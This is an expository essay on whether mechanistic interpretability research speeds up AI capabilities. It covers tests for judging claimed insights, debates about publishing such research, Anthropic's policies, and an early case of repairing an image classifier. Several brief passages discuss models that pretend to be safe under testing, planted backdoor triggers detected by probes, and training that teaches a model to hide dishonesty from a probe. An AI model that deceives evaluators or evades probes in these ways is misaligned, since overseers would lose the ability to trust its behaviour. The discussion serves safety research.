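# Whether mechanistic interpretability research yields capabilities insights

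## What interpretability research studies and what would count as a capabilities insight

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into parts and algorithms that people can understand. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the motivation comes from AI safety, because a company that could read a model's internal workings might catch deception or dangerous abilities that ordinary testing misses.

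The same understanding might also help a company build a stronger or cheaper model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists improving training and inference (running a finished model) among the field's goals, alongside monitoring models and predicting their behaviour. A benefit to capabilities would therefore not be a surprising side effect. Whether interpretability findings have produced more capable models is a separate, empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

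### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, which the rest of the model reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

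The streams then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020). Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron. Each block reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If *h* is the stream on entering a layer, then leaving aside a rescaling step:

- after attention: *h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)
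- after the MLP: *h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each block only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the original vector plus each block's contribution. Researchers can therefore separate this sum and study one contribution at a time.

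Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several *attention heads* working in parallel, and for each token a head computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token so far to get a score, then rescales the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights and writes the result into the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the queries and keys determine which tokens a head reads from, separately from the values and output step, which determine what it copies. The weights for a whole text form an *attention pattern*, which can be drawn as a heat map. The number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts require a lot of computation, and many proposals for more efficient models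 try to trim or replace attention.

An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of units called neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Researchers have linked these blocks to the recall of facts. MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, so in a transformer with no attention, nothing before the current token could affect the prediction. Such a model could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

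### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, vary with the text. Single neurons are poor units for studying activations because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers have turned to *features*, directions in a network's activity that stand for a recognisable concept. One example is a direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a chat model will refuse a request. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal.

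*Superposition* is the leading explanation for why individual neurons have mixed meanings. Under this explanation, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions might hold 10,000 concepts, with few in use at once. This remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons took on mixed meanings even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

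A *sparse autoencoder* is a small auxiliary network meant to separate the overlapping features in a model's activity. It learns to rewrite that activity as a sum of many features, with only a few active at a time. The responses of a neuron that reacts to both legal language and DNA sequences, for example, might be split into a separate feature for each. A *circuit* is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of computation. The best-known circuits involve *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Given "ABABA", they predict "B".

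The evidence for claims about features and circuits varies a good deal in strength. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activity. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, probes detected almost perfectly whether a deliberately planted trigger for bad behaviour was active. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To establish cause, researchers have to intervene. *Ablation* means removing a component and observing how the model's behaviour changes. An analyst who suspects that a certain head copies names can set its output to zero and check whether the model still completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". *Steering* means shifting a model's activity along a chosen direction. For instance, researchers can add or subtract the refusal direction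 to push the model towards or away from refusing.

### Capabilities insights and three routes to them

A capabilities insight is a finding that helps developers make models more able in general, or equally able at lower cost. Lower cost counts because a company that can serve the same model with half the memory can put the savings toward a bigger one. The definition excludes findings that only describe a model, however deep, and changes that only make a model safer or more polite.

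*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, collects the opinions of several researchers. One of these researchers, Stephen Casper, observed that techniques which make networks easier to interpret, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck, tend to harm performance. Another, Neel Nanda, expected that using interpretability to assist reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training chat models on people's preferences, would boost both capabilities and alignment.

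Interpretability could yield such an insight by suggesting a **new design**. If researchers find that transformers solve a problem with a particular mechanism, engineers can build that mechanism, or a substitute that needs less compute, into a new architecture. The finding can come from a tiny model, since engineers reuse only the idea.

Interpretability could also help with **finding faults** in a particular model, such as dead components or a few activations so large that they interfere with compression, so that the analyst can repair them. In an early 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda was far more concerned about this kind of work on frontier models than about general insights into deep learning, which he expected to help both safety and capabilities. But the one example he said had made him more concerned was a general insight. It was a new architecture that seemed to draw on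 induction heads, which he and his colleagues had first described in two-layer models. It is not obvious that he ranked the two dangers correctly.

Finally, developers could use an interpretability measurement as a **training signal**. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the model's outputs, but a developer could add a term to the training objective that depends on the model's internals, such as a probe's reading. Nanda mentioned this in the same interview as one of the field's more ambitious uses. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he raised the known hazard that training on the measurement may break it and make the failures subtler. A model can lower a probe's reading for dishonesty by becoming more honest, or by representing dishonesty somewhere the probe does not measure.

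### Five tests for a claimed insight

Cases of all three kinds become comparable if one puts the same five questions to each.

The *credit* test is whether the later authors credit the interpretability finding. It is the easiest test to apply and the weakest. Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, including courtesy and to make a design look principled. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* noted that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances several times before, but that to his knowledge none of those advances had reached state-of-the-art models. A lack of credit is also weak evidence, since companies seldom publish the reasoning behind their products.

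*Design* concerns whether the finding shaped what the authors built. A paper can mention induction heads in its introduction and then describe an architecture that would have been the same without that finding. Better evidence is a component that performs the function the finding described, or an experiment that the authors ran because of the finding. For claims about a fault or a training signal, the evidence is a repair or a training term that depends on what the analysis revealed.

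To pass the *gain* test, a result must beat a well-tuned baseline, the ordinary model used for comparison, at equal compute. The baseline must be well tuned because how well a model trains depends on settings such as the learning rate, and researchers have an incentive to tune their own design more carefully than its rival. Compute must be equal because a design that wins after twice as much training may have won because of the extra training. For a claim about efficiency, the new version must match the baseline's quality while using less time or memory.

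The test of *scale* is whether the gain holds in large or shipped models. Interpretability findings often come from very small models. Elhage and colleagues, for example, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Even when large models contain the same mechanism, a design that makes it easier to learn may no longer help, because large models have enough capacity and data to learn it unaided. The LessWrong commenter attributed this to the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power overtake methods that build in human knowledge. When another reader asked for exceptions besides attention itself, the reply listed residual connections, layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and better positional encodings, which tell a transformer the order of its tokens.

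Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, draws a different lesson from positional encodings. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that researchers arrived at the better encodings by studying what transformers had learned, and that the improvement helped scaling without building in human knowledge. He reads the Bitter Lesson as an argument against heavily customised designs, which ideas from interpretability need not involve. That seems right, but researchers would still have to test whether each idea works at scale.

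A finding's contribution is *counterfactual* if the advance would not have come as soon without it. Hobbhahn and Chan judged in 2023 that, with two exceptions, work on interpreting concrete networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains". This can't be tested directly, so the evidence comes from earlier papers with the same idea, rival groups that reached it another way, and the dates on which each appeared. The number of alternatives also matters. A reply in the LessWrong discussion argued that a new route to an improvement may be worth nothing if many others exist, but can be worth a great deal if it is the only workable route to something hard.

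Some of these questions can't be answered in every case. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a commercial model uses a particular idea, and OpenAI had not disclosed even the size of the model behind ChatGPT when Nanda gave his interview. Missing evidence of this kind does not mean that an idea failed the test.

The tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers discover heads in a small language model that match each closing bracket in code to its opening bracket. Another group reads the paper and builds BracketNet, a transformer with a dedicated memory for open brackets. They thank the earlier researchers on the first page of their own paper, and the new memory clearly copies the mechanism those researchers found, so BracketNet passes the tests of credit and design. With 150 million parameters, it makes 3% fewer errors on code than a standard transformer.

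Then a third group retrains the standard transformer with a better learning rate, at the same compute, and the 3% improvement disappears, so BracketNet fails on gain. It also fails on scale, because ordinary transformers with seven billion parameters learn bracket matching early in training without help, and no developer adopts the new memory. It fails on the counterfactual because specialists in formal languages had proposed nearly the same device four years earlier, for reasons unrelated to the study of attention heads. A survey that counted acknowledgements would list BracketNet as a capability gain from interpretability, even though it improved nobody's models.

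### Where the boundary of the field is in dispute

All five tests assume that one can recognise an interpretability finding, but researchers disagree about what counts as one. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical use covers only research into the causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output, while the broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural use covers whatever comes out of the community that formed around Anthropic's work and AI safety, while the broad cultural use covers all interpretability research.

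Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. He and others later moved on to language models, where academics had been studying attention, neurons and probes for years, often with similar methods. People then applied the label inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that Nanda's guide to the field classed swapping activations between two runs of a model as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. One academic suggested that the difference lay mainly in the authors' social network.

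Several recent definitions try to restore technical criteria for what counts as mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires that an explanation concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain and be falsifiable. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), specifies that the causal chain must be continuous and step-by-step, which rules out mere statistical correlation. Barez and colleagues ask for engagement with a model's internals and causal claims based on intervention. Some researchers go further and require the complete path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the original account of induction heads would not meet this standard.

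These definitions differ most on informal analysis of attention patterns. For example, an engineer might plot a model's attention weights, notice that much of the attention goes to the first token of every text, and change the software accordingly. Potts writes that such analysis may be free-form and ad hoc, "but it is still interpretability work", and he credits the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements. He also rejects the idea that work stops being interpretability once it improves a model, since he thinks the best techniques are often those that developers can use directly on a model. Under the stricter definitions, the plot alone would not qualify, though an ablation that tested what the engineer saw in it might. Sharkey and colleagues add that studying attention patterns can often mislead, which is a practical reason for a stricter definition.

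Whether interpretability research yields capabilities insights can depend on how the research is defined. Potts's list of successes is long partly because he defines it broadly. His definition is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether looking inside models helps people build better ones. The worry about safety research is narrower, since it concerns what developers gain from papers that a particular community chooses to publish. If an engineer plots attention weights to fix a memory problem but has read none of those papers, the fix is weak evidence that the papers help developers.

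## The worry about capabilities and Anthropic's view of its interpretability work

Safety researchers who worry about publishing interpretability work tend to reason as follows:

1. Understanding how a system works makes it easier to improve.
2. Far more people and money go into making AI systems more capable than into making them safe.
3. Anyone can read a published finding, so most of the people who put it to use will be working on capabilities.

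If all of this holds, publication could speed up capabilities more than safety, leaving less time to make AI systems safe before dangerous ones arrive. Hobbhahn and Chan examined this argument in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* and concluded that whether to publish depends on how much a given piece of work helps *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and how easily others could use it to advance capabilities.

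### From understanding a model to improving it

In many sciences, understanding has led to improvement. Hobbhahn and Chan point to biology, where a better grasp of how the body works led to better medicine, and they think interpretability research could improve neural networks in more than one way. It might suggest new designs, or researchers might make a network more capable by accident while trying to make it more interpretable. Interpretability tools might also help developers try changes and check the results faster. Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model (training it further on a narrower set of examples) to follow a certain rule. By looking inside the model, the developer could see whether it has learned the rule or only a shortcut that gives the same answers on the test, and could correct the training data the same day.

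The evidence in 2023 gave this worry limited support. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. The closest was SoLU, a change to a language model's neurons that made more of them understandable with almost no loss in performance. They found very few capability gains from interpretability research, with two exceptions. Both were papers in the line of research that includes the sequence models H3 and Hyena, and their authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads had been a core motivation. Most advances had come from people who combined high-level ideas with trial and error, without understanding in detail what their networks were doing.

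Hobbhahn and Chan took little comfort from this. They thought the capabilities risk of interpretability probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools yield better insights that anyone can use. On this view, interpretability had done little for capabilities because it lagged too far behind the models it studies to be much use to anyone, and that could change once it caught up.

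A contributor to the post who appears only as "Lucius" put the point more strongly. Lucius guessed that aligning a language model and detecting deception in it would require understanding such models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. People who understood models that well could probably also design much better ones. Lucius saw little sign that current architectures, which researchers had found mostly by guesswork, are anywhere near the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

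The proportionality claim is plausible as a rough tendency, but it can't be strictly true if Hobbhahn and Chan's advice makes sense. They recommend publishing a finding widely when its capabilities potential is low relative to its value for alignment, and restricting it when the potential is high. If risk were exactly proportional to usefulness, every finding would have the same ratio, and researchers couldn't use it to decide what to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan expect large differences between findings. They consider foundational insights the most dangerous, since these can lead to new architectures or training methods. Detection methods such as probing seem less risky to them, and a paper that reports one more circuit carries very little risk.

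Sorting findings this way requires researchers to judge each one before they know what others will do with it, which may take years to become clear. The few findings that matter most may also be the hardest to judge. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a handful of findings to have most of the effect, good and bad. They imagine a breakthrough in understanding superposition that lets researchers read off the computations of large models, and also lets engineers cut the compute transformers need by a factor of ten. A group that has published five minor papers without harm has therefore learned little about whether a major one would be harmless, and it can't withdraw that paper once people have read it.

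### Who would make use of the findings

The argument's claim about numbers seems the easiest to accept. Hobbhahn and Chan write that most people in machine learning do not care about alignment and work on advancing capabilities either for their own sake or because it helps them publish and get jobs. A paper at a large conference will mostly reach these people, though alignment researchers may study it more carefully.

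But the same numbers can support publication if what matters is the relative pace of the two fields. Suppose 300 people work on interpretability for safety and 30,000 work on capabilities, and a new paper saves a month's work for 60 of the safety researchers and 600 of the capabilities researchers. Capabilities research gets ten times the total benefit, but the paper has helped a fifth of the safety researchers and only one in fifty of the capabilities researchers, so it has sped up safety research by a larger proportion.

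Despite this reply, the worry would still hold if interpretability findings were unusually useful to capabilities researchers compared with the thousands of other papers they could read. That seems unlikely for a typical paper, which doesn't try to get better performance out of training, but more plausible for an occasional finding about a general mechanism. The worry would also hold if safety needs a certain number of calendar years, regardless of its share of the talent. Someone who believes this would count the 600 months saved on capabilities as a loss, whatever happened to the ratio.

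Publication could also do harm without yielding capabilities insights, though Hobbhahn and Chan consider these harms much less important. Companies might train their models against published tests for deception and so make the tests unreliable, just as training against a probe can make the probe unreliable. Descriptions of how networks work might add to excitement about AI. Future models might read about how people measure their safety, since filters on training data and web access are never perfect.

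### Whether safety or capabilities would benefit first

People who agree that interpretability will eventually help both safety and capabilities still disagree about which benefits will arrive first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supports interpretability research. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field ever made enough progress to matter for safety, researchers would first stumble on serious capabilities improvements, and that they would need to start working privately before that happened.

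Lucius's example helps explain why. If alignment requires an almost complete understanding of a model, the safety benefit comes only at the end of a long research programme, but a capabilities researcher needs just one good idea from along the way.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up his exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. In Olah's view, machine learning researchers mostly made progress by trying techniques on benchmarks and keeping whatever worked. He hoped that interpretability would allow *deliberate design*, in which researchers first find out why a model behaves as it does and then use that understanding to improve it. Olah compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise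 what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have watched an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when nobody has done the analysis.

Hubinger asked whether this would speed up capabilities, and answered that it probably would. Olah agreed that this was a real downside but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger. He thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If it could, capabilities would advance faster, but the field would also shift towards building models it understands, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If it couldn't, neither effect would occur, but researchers could still use interpretability to check finished models for problems.

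This argument depends on the acceleration and the change in practice happening together. But developers can benefit from deliberate design without adopting all of it. A developer can build a single idea from an interpretability paper into a new architecture and otherwise keep working by trial and error, which brings the acceleration without the change in practice. Similarly, Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a world with more efficient and more interpretable models might be better than one whose capabilities come from scale and guesswork, but they expected others to quickly modify the interpretable architectures by trial and error, in ways that made them harder to interpret.

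In replies to readers' comments on Hubinger's account, Olah called trial and error and architecture search formidable, and thought interpretability would need to make a lot of progress before designs based on it could seriously compete with them. By then, he argued, it would already have benefited safety. The best candidate he could offer for a case of interpretability improving capabilities was the removal of checkerboard artifacts from generated images. He added that he would be a little more cautious about his argument if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

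It seemed to one reader that knowing what the weights of a particular trained model do is very good for safety, while knowing why an architecture or training method works helps capabilities a lot and safety not much. Olah replied that many people expect knowledge of particular models to lead to knowledge of what makes a good architecture. A typical experiment shows whether the model did better or worse than the baseline, which is one or two bits of information, and looking inside the model could provide far more.

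Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which a group of neurons that detect curved surfaces and three-dimensional shape forms in one specific place. This suggested that developers could improve the model's detection of shape by adding neurons there. But while he and his colleagues were working this out, someone else had added new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

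The InceptionV1 story is decent evidence that Olah's view was right in 2019. But it is about diagnosing one network, where guessing turned out to be faster. It is much weaker evidence about general mechanisms, which engineers can learn about once and use in every later model.

Olah's condition is also hard to act on. He did not specify how much acceleration would trigger it, or what a more cautious researcher should do differently. He had asked a number of respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all of them wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. He concluded that once interpretability could do this, it would grow much faster and start to help capabilities. The field would therefore fill up with people who joined it to improve their models just when more caution was needed.

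### Nanda's and Casper's replies

Neel Nanda thinks researchers should spend less effort deciding what to publish and more deciding what to study. In his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he argued that a project whose results would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. He wanted a large interpretability field that values scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better were the way to gain status in it. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard because a large field would have to include academics who are excited about capabilities.

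Nanda was concerned about direct effects on capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. He thought it too difficult and paralysing to worry about indirect effects, such as attracting more people to the field or producing a basic insight that someone else later builds on. He thought a better understanding of superposition was well worth any advance in capabilities it might bring. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

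That test would stop very few papers, because almost every interpretability paper adds to the understanding of models. The work on induction heads, for example, explained something about transformers and also gave designers of new architectures an idea. Nanda's broader point about priorities is more persuasive. A researcher choosing between projects can still avoid one whose main use would be to make training cheaper, but has far fewer options once a result is finished.

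Stephen Casper observed in a post that techniques for making networks more interpretable tend to harm performance, which also counts against the worry. His examples included bottlenecks, adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the network), compression, and methods that push a network to keep different properties or functions in separate parts. He allowed for exceptions, including some architectures and tools for editing what a model knows. He thought publishing might be especially important where the trade-off does exist.

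Casper's observation addresses only part of the worry, because it applies to methods that change how developers build or train a network. Most mechanistic interpretability studies an ordinary network after training without changing it, so it does not reduce performance. People worry instead that others might use ideas from this work. Casper also argued that basic research on how machine learning works raises the same question, whether or not it is called interpretability. He suspected that much mechanistic work mattered little to engineers on either side, at a time when reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also came out of alignment research, was changing the world.

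### How Anthropic classes its interpretability research

Anthropic set out its position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which divides the company's research into three areas:

- **Capabilities** research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task. Work that makes language models more efficient belongs here.
- **Alignment capabilities** research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic's examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, its method for replacing some of that human feedback with feedback from a model.
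- **Alignment science** tries to establish whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. Anthropic puts the broad area of mechanistic interpretability here, together with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and research on how models generalise from their training data.

Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. It calls mechanistic interpretability a big, risky bet, and hopes the work will eventually allow something like a code review of a model, in which auditors either find unsafe parts or give strong guarantees that the model is safe. Its main concern is a model that behaves well even in very hard tests because it is pretending to be safe. Anthropic thinks other methods could hardly tell such a model from a safe one, and that interpretability would make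 the task "merely very difficult".

The three areas classify research by its aim, and research aimed at safety can still affect capabilities. Anthropic accepts this for reinforcement learning from human feedback. When critics asked whether that method was "really" safety research, since it also makes models more commercially valuable, Anthropic answered that it was. Placing interpretability under alignment science therefore leaves open how much it helps capabilities. Anthropic lists among its interpretability successes a mechanism that seems to drive much of *in-context learning*, a model's improvement on a task from material in its prompt. The mechanism is induction heads, which Hobbhahn and Chan cite as the finding that capabilities researchers had used.

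Anthropic keeps most capabilities work private but publishes a good deal of interpretability research, so it is fair to infer that it regards interpretability as one of the least dual-use kinds of safety research, meaning those least likely to make AI more powerful as well as safer. However, Core Views does not make this claim, and neither does *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urges companies, academics and governments to speed up this research. The closest Amodei came was a remark that accelerating interpretability, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and restricting chip exports to China all have "few meaningful downsides".

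In 2023, Olah described a more guarded approach, writing that Anthropic does not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". The company weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and difficult cases go through a formal review for *infohazards*, information that could do harm if known. He declined to explain what the company considers safe to publish because he thought discussing it publicly in detail would be irresponsible.

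Anthropic's stated policy is to judge each interpretability paper individually rather than exempt them as a class. Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is, because they can't see which papers the company held back or why. A steady flow of interpretability papers is consistent with both a careful review that found them harmless and a lax one.

Amodei also gave a commercial motive in his essay, writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a high value on explanations for decisions. He gave the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions and so rules out opaque models. He told competitors who didn't want Anthropic to gain this advantage to invest more in interpretability themselves.

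This plan departs less from Core Views than it may seem. Explaining why a bank's model turned down a mortgage application does not make the model more capable or cheaper, so selling explanations does not amount to a capabilities insight. It would enlarge the market for AI, and some of the revenue would presumably pay for bigger models, but that is true of anything that makes AI more trustworthy.

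Amodei also hopes to give models the equivalent of a brain scan, which bears more directly on the worry about capabilities. The scan would look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around safeguards, and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. A company that knew why its model was bad at some kind of reasoning would have a strong incentive to fix it. Amodei did warn against training production models directly on interpretability outputs, but his reason was that this would make the outputs less reliable as a safety check.

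Amodei agreed with Olah about the timing. He described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models, in which each advance in interpretability helps people find problems, even before they understand models completely. In support, he reported an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is weak evidence against Lucius's view that safety must wait until people can write a language model by hand, because the teams knew there was something to find. Ruling out deception in a model that nobody has tampered with is harder.

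### Publication policies and the cost of secrecy

Researchers have proposed publication policies ranging from releasing nearly everything to sharing results only within a closed group. The case for open publication is mostly practical. Hobbhahn and Chan think that alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who build on one another's work, and that newcomers without connections can't build on documents that circulate privately. Authors who expect strangers to read their work explain it better and check it more thoroughly. Publications also help researchers get jobs and grants, and make the field known to others in machine learning. A contributor identified only as "Richard" thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good, and that the risks of doing so ranked far below other things the community should worry about.

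Hobbhahn and Chan themselves recommend *differential publishing*, in which the audience for a finding depends on its risk. They list four levels, in order of increasing effort and readership:

1. a private document for a few people whom the authors trust to keep it confidential;
2. a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually high share of readers care about alignment;
3. a public preprint, which authors need if academics are to take notice;
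4. a paper at a leading conference.

The levels are only approximate. Nanda's research on *grokking*, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, circulated widely among academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral. Still, Hobbhahn and Chan argue that authors often lose less than they assume by restricting their audience, because most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a small community working on similar topics. They advise caution by default with foundational insights and suggest that less experienced researchers ask someone senior. They also tell beginners not to worry much, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything dangerous. Anthropic's release review follows the same principle, with the company's staff making the judgement.

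Soares would go further. In his part of the post, he said that if he had magical powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but with no one else. They would also commit not to use the results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He thought it much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities research, and did not claim that interpretability should be the first to go private.

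Lucius pointed out that safety researchers had little of the infrastructure such a community would need. They would have to vet members and sign non-disclosure agreements, or at least get used to informal agreements based on honour. Lucius wanted them to start early, because trust between organisations takes time to build and they may not have that time later.

Some organisations already kept research private. In a short 2023 discussion, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, participants mentioned Conjecture, an AI safety company that had made parts of its policy public, and recalled with some uncertainty that MIRI did not publish by default. One said that Anthropic's procedure did not seem very public.

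How much secrecy would hold back interpretability depends on how one expects the field to succeed. If the decisive step is a single theoretical insight, a small group could find it and keep it secret without losing much. If interpretability develops as most software does, through thousands of users who report faults and make small improvements, a closed group would make much less progress. Tools that let any developer look inside a model would also spread the habit of checking models, which a private network could not do.

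The study of induction heads gives some support to the case for openness. Olah acknowledged that a bug in his code had led him and his colleagues to misunderstand the particular induction heads in the two-layer models of their 2021 paper. Researchers elsewhere read the published work and clarified what such heads do, which he welcomed. He also thought that some of them were presenting as corrections points his team had already understood, but they could argue about this in public because everyone could read the paper. Since researchers can misread their own example even in a landmark paper, a finding that only ten trusted people have seen is more likely to be wrong.

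Casper, by contrast, argued in Hobbhahn and Chan's post that it is often better not to do research that seems too dangerous to release, since people can misuse or copy even private research. He thought that anyone who does take on risky work should have no stake in the profits that might result. An AI company would find that standard difficult to meet. Anthropic trains its own frontier models, and the procedure that Olah described governs what the company releases to others. When reviewers hold back an interpretability finding because it could accelerate capabilities, nothing in that procedure stops Anthropic's own capabilities researchers from using it.

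## Two early cases from image models

Researchers were changing networks based on what they saw inside them well before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability". Two papers on image models, from 2013 and 2016, are early examples. In both, the people who found the fault also fixed it, so there is little doubt that the analysis influenced the fix. It is less clear how much the fixes helped, or whether the analysis was needed to find them.

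### Zeiler and Fergus's repair of an image classifier

In 2012 AlexNet, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its *top-5* error, the share of images for which the right category was not among its five best guesses, was 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain in much detail why the network did so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that without such an explanation "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

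AlexNet is a *convolutional* network, which processes an image with small grids of weights called filters. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every stop, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. A high total means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The *stride* is the number of pixels between stops. The totals for one filter form a *feature map*, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Some layers also *pool* their maps, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

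Researchers could already draw the first layer's filters as little pictures, because those filters act directly on pixels. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus attached a second network, a *deconvnet*, that runs the first one backwards. It starts from a single activation:

1. Set every other activation in the layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling by putting each value back where the largest value had been. (The deconvnet needs a record of these positions from the forward pass.)
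3. Set any negative values to zero, as the original network does.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread the values over the layer below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 down to the pixels.

The output resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that caused the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus made these projections for the nine images that activated each feature map most strongly. For one map in the fifth layer, the projections highlighted grass in the background of all nine image patches, which otherwise seemed to have little in common. To check the method, they moved a grey square around test images, and activity in a map fell sharply when the square covered the region the projection had highlighted.

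When Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to AlexNet, they saw two faults. The first-layer filters picked up very fine detail and very broad patches, but little in between. The second layer showed *aliasing*, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart, like the shimmer of a striped shirt on television. They blamed the first layer's stride of 4 pixels. They cut the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7, and they also listed a second-layer stride of 2 with their results. They noticed that a few first-layer filters came to dominate the others during training, so they also scaled back any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size.

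The table gives their error rates for single networks on ImageNet's validation images.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as its makers reported it | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Their revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| The revised network with wider layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The case passes the credit test easily. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that they changed the first two layers after inspecting the visualisations, and six years later *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gave the same account. The case does nearly as well on design, since the changes fixed faults they had seen. But only one of those faults, the aliasing in the second layer, required the deconvnet to find. Anyone who plotted AlexNet's first-layer filters the old way could have noticed the other,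 the gap between fine and broad patterns.

Zeiler and Fergus had a sound baseline for measuring the gain, because their copy of AlexNet came within 0.1 percentage points of the published result. But their revised network also included a change unrelated to the visualisations. Krizhevsky had split AlexNet across two graphics processors and left out many of the connections in layers 3 to 5, and Zeiler and Fergus restored them. They reported no run that changed only the filters and strides. When they later widened layers 3 to 5, top-5 error fell by another half a point, so some of the original 1.6-point improvement may have come from the extra capacity that the restored connections added.

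The modified network also used more compute than the original. Halving the stride means each filter is applied at about four times as many positions, so even with smaller filters the first layer performs about 1.6 times as many multiplications. The restored connections add more. These differences make it uncertain how much of the improvement was due to interpretability, though they don't make the improvement illusory.

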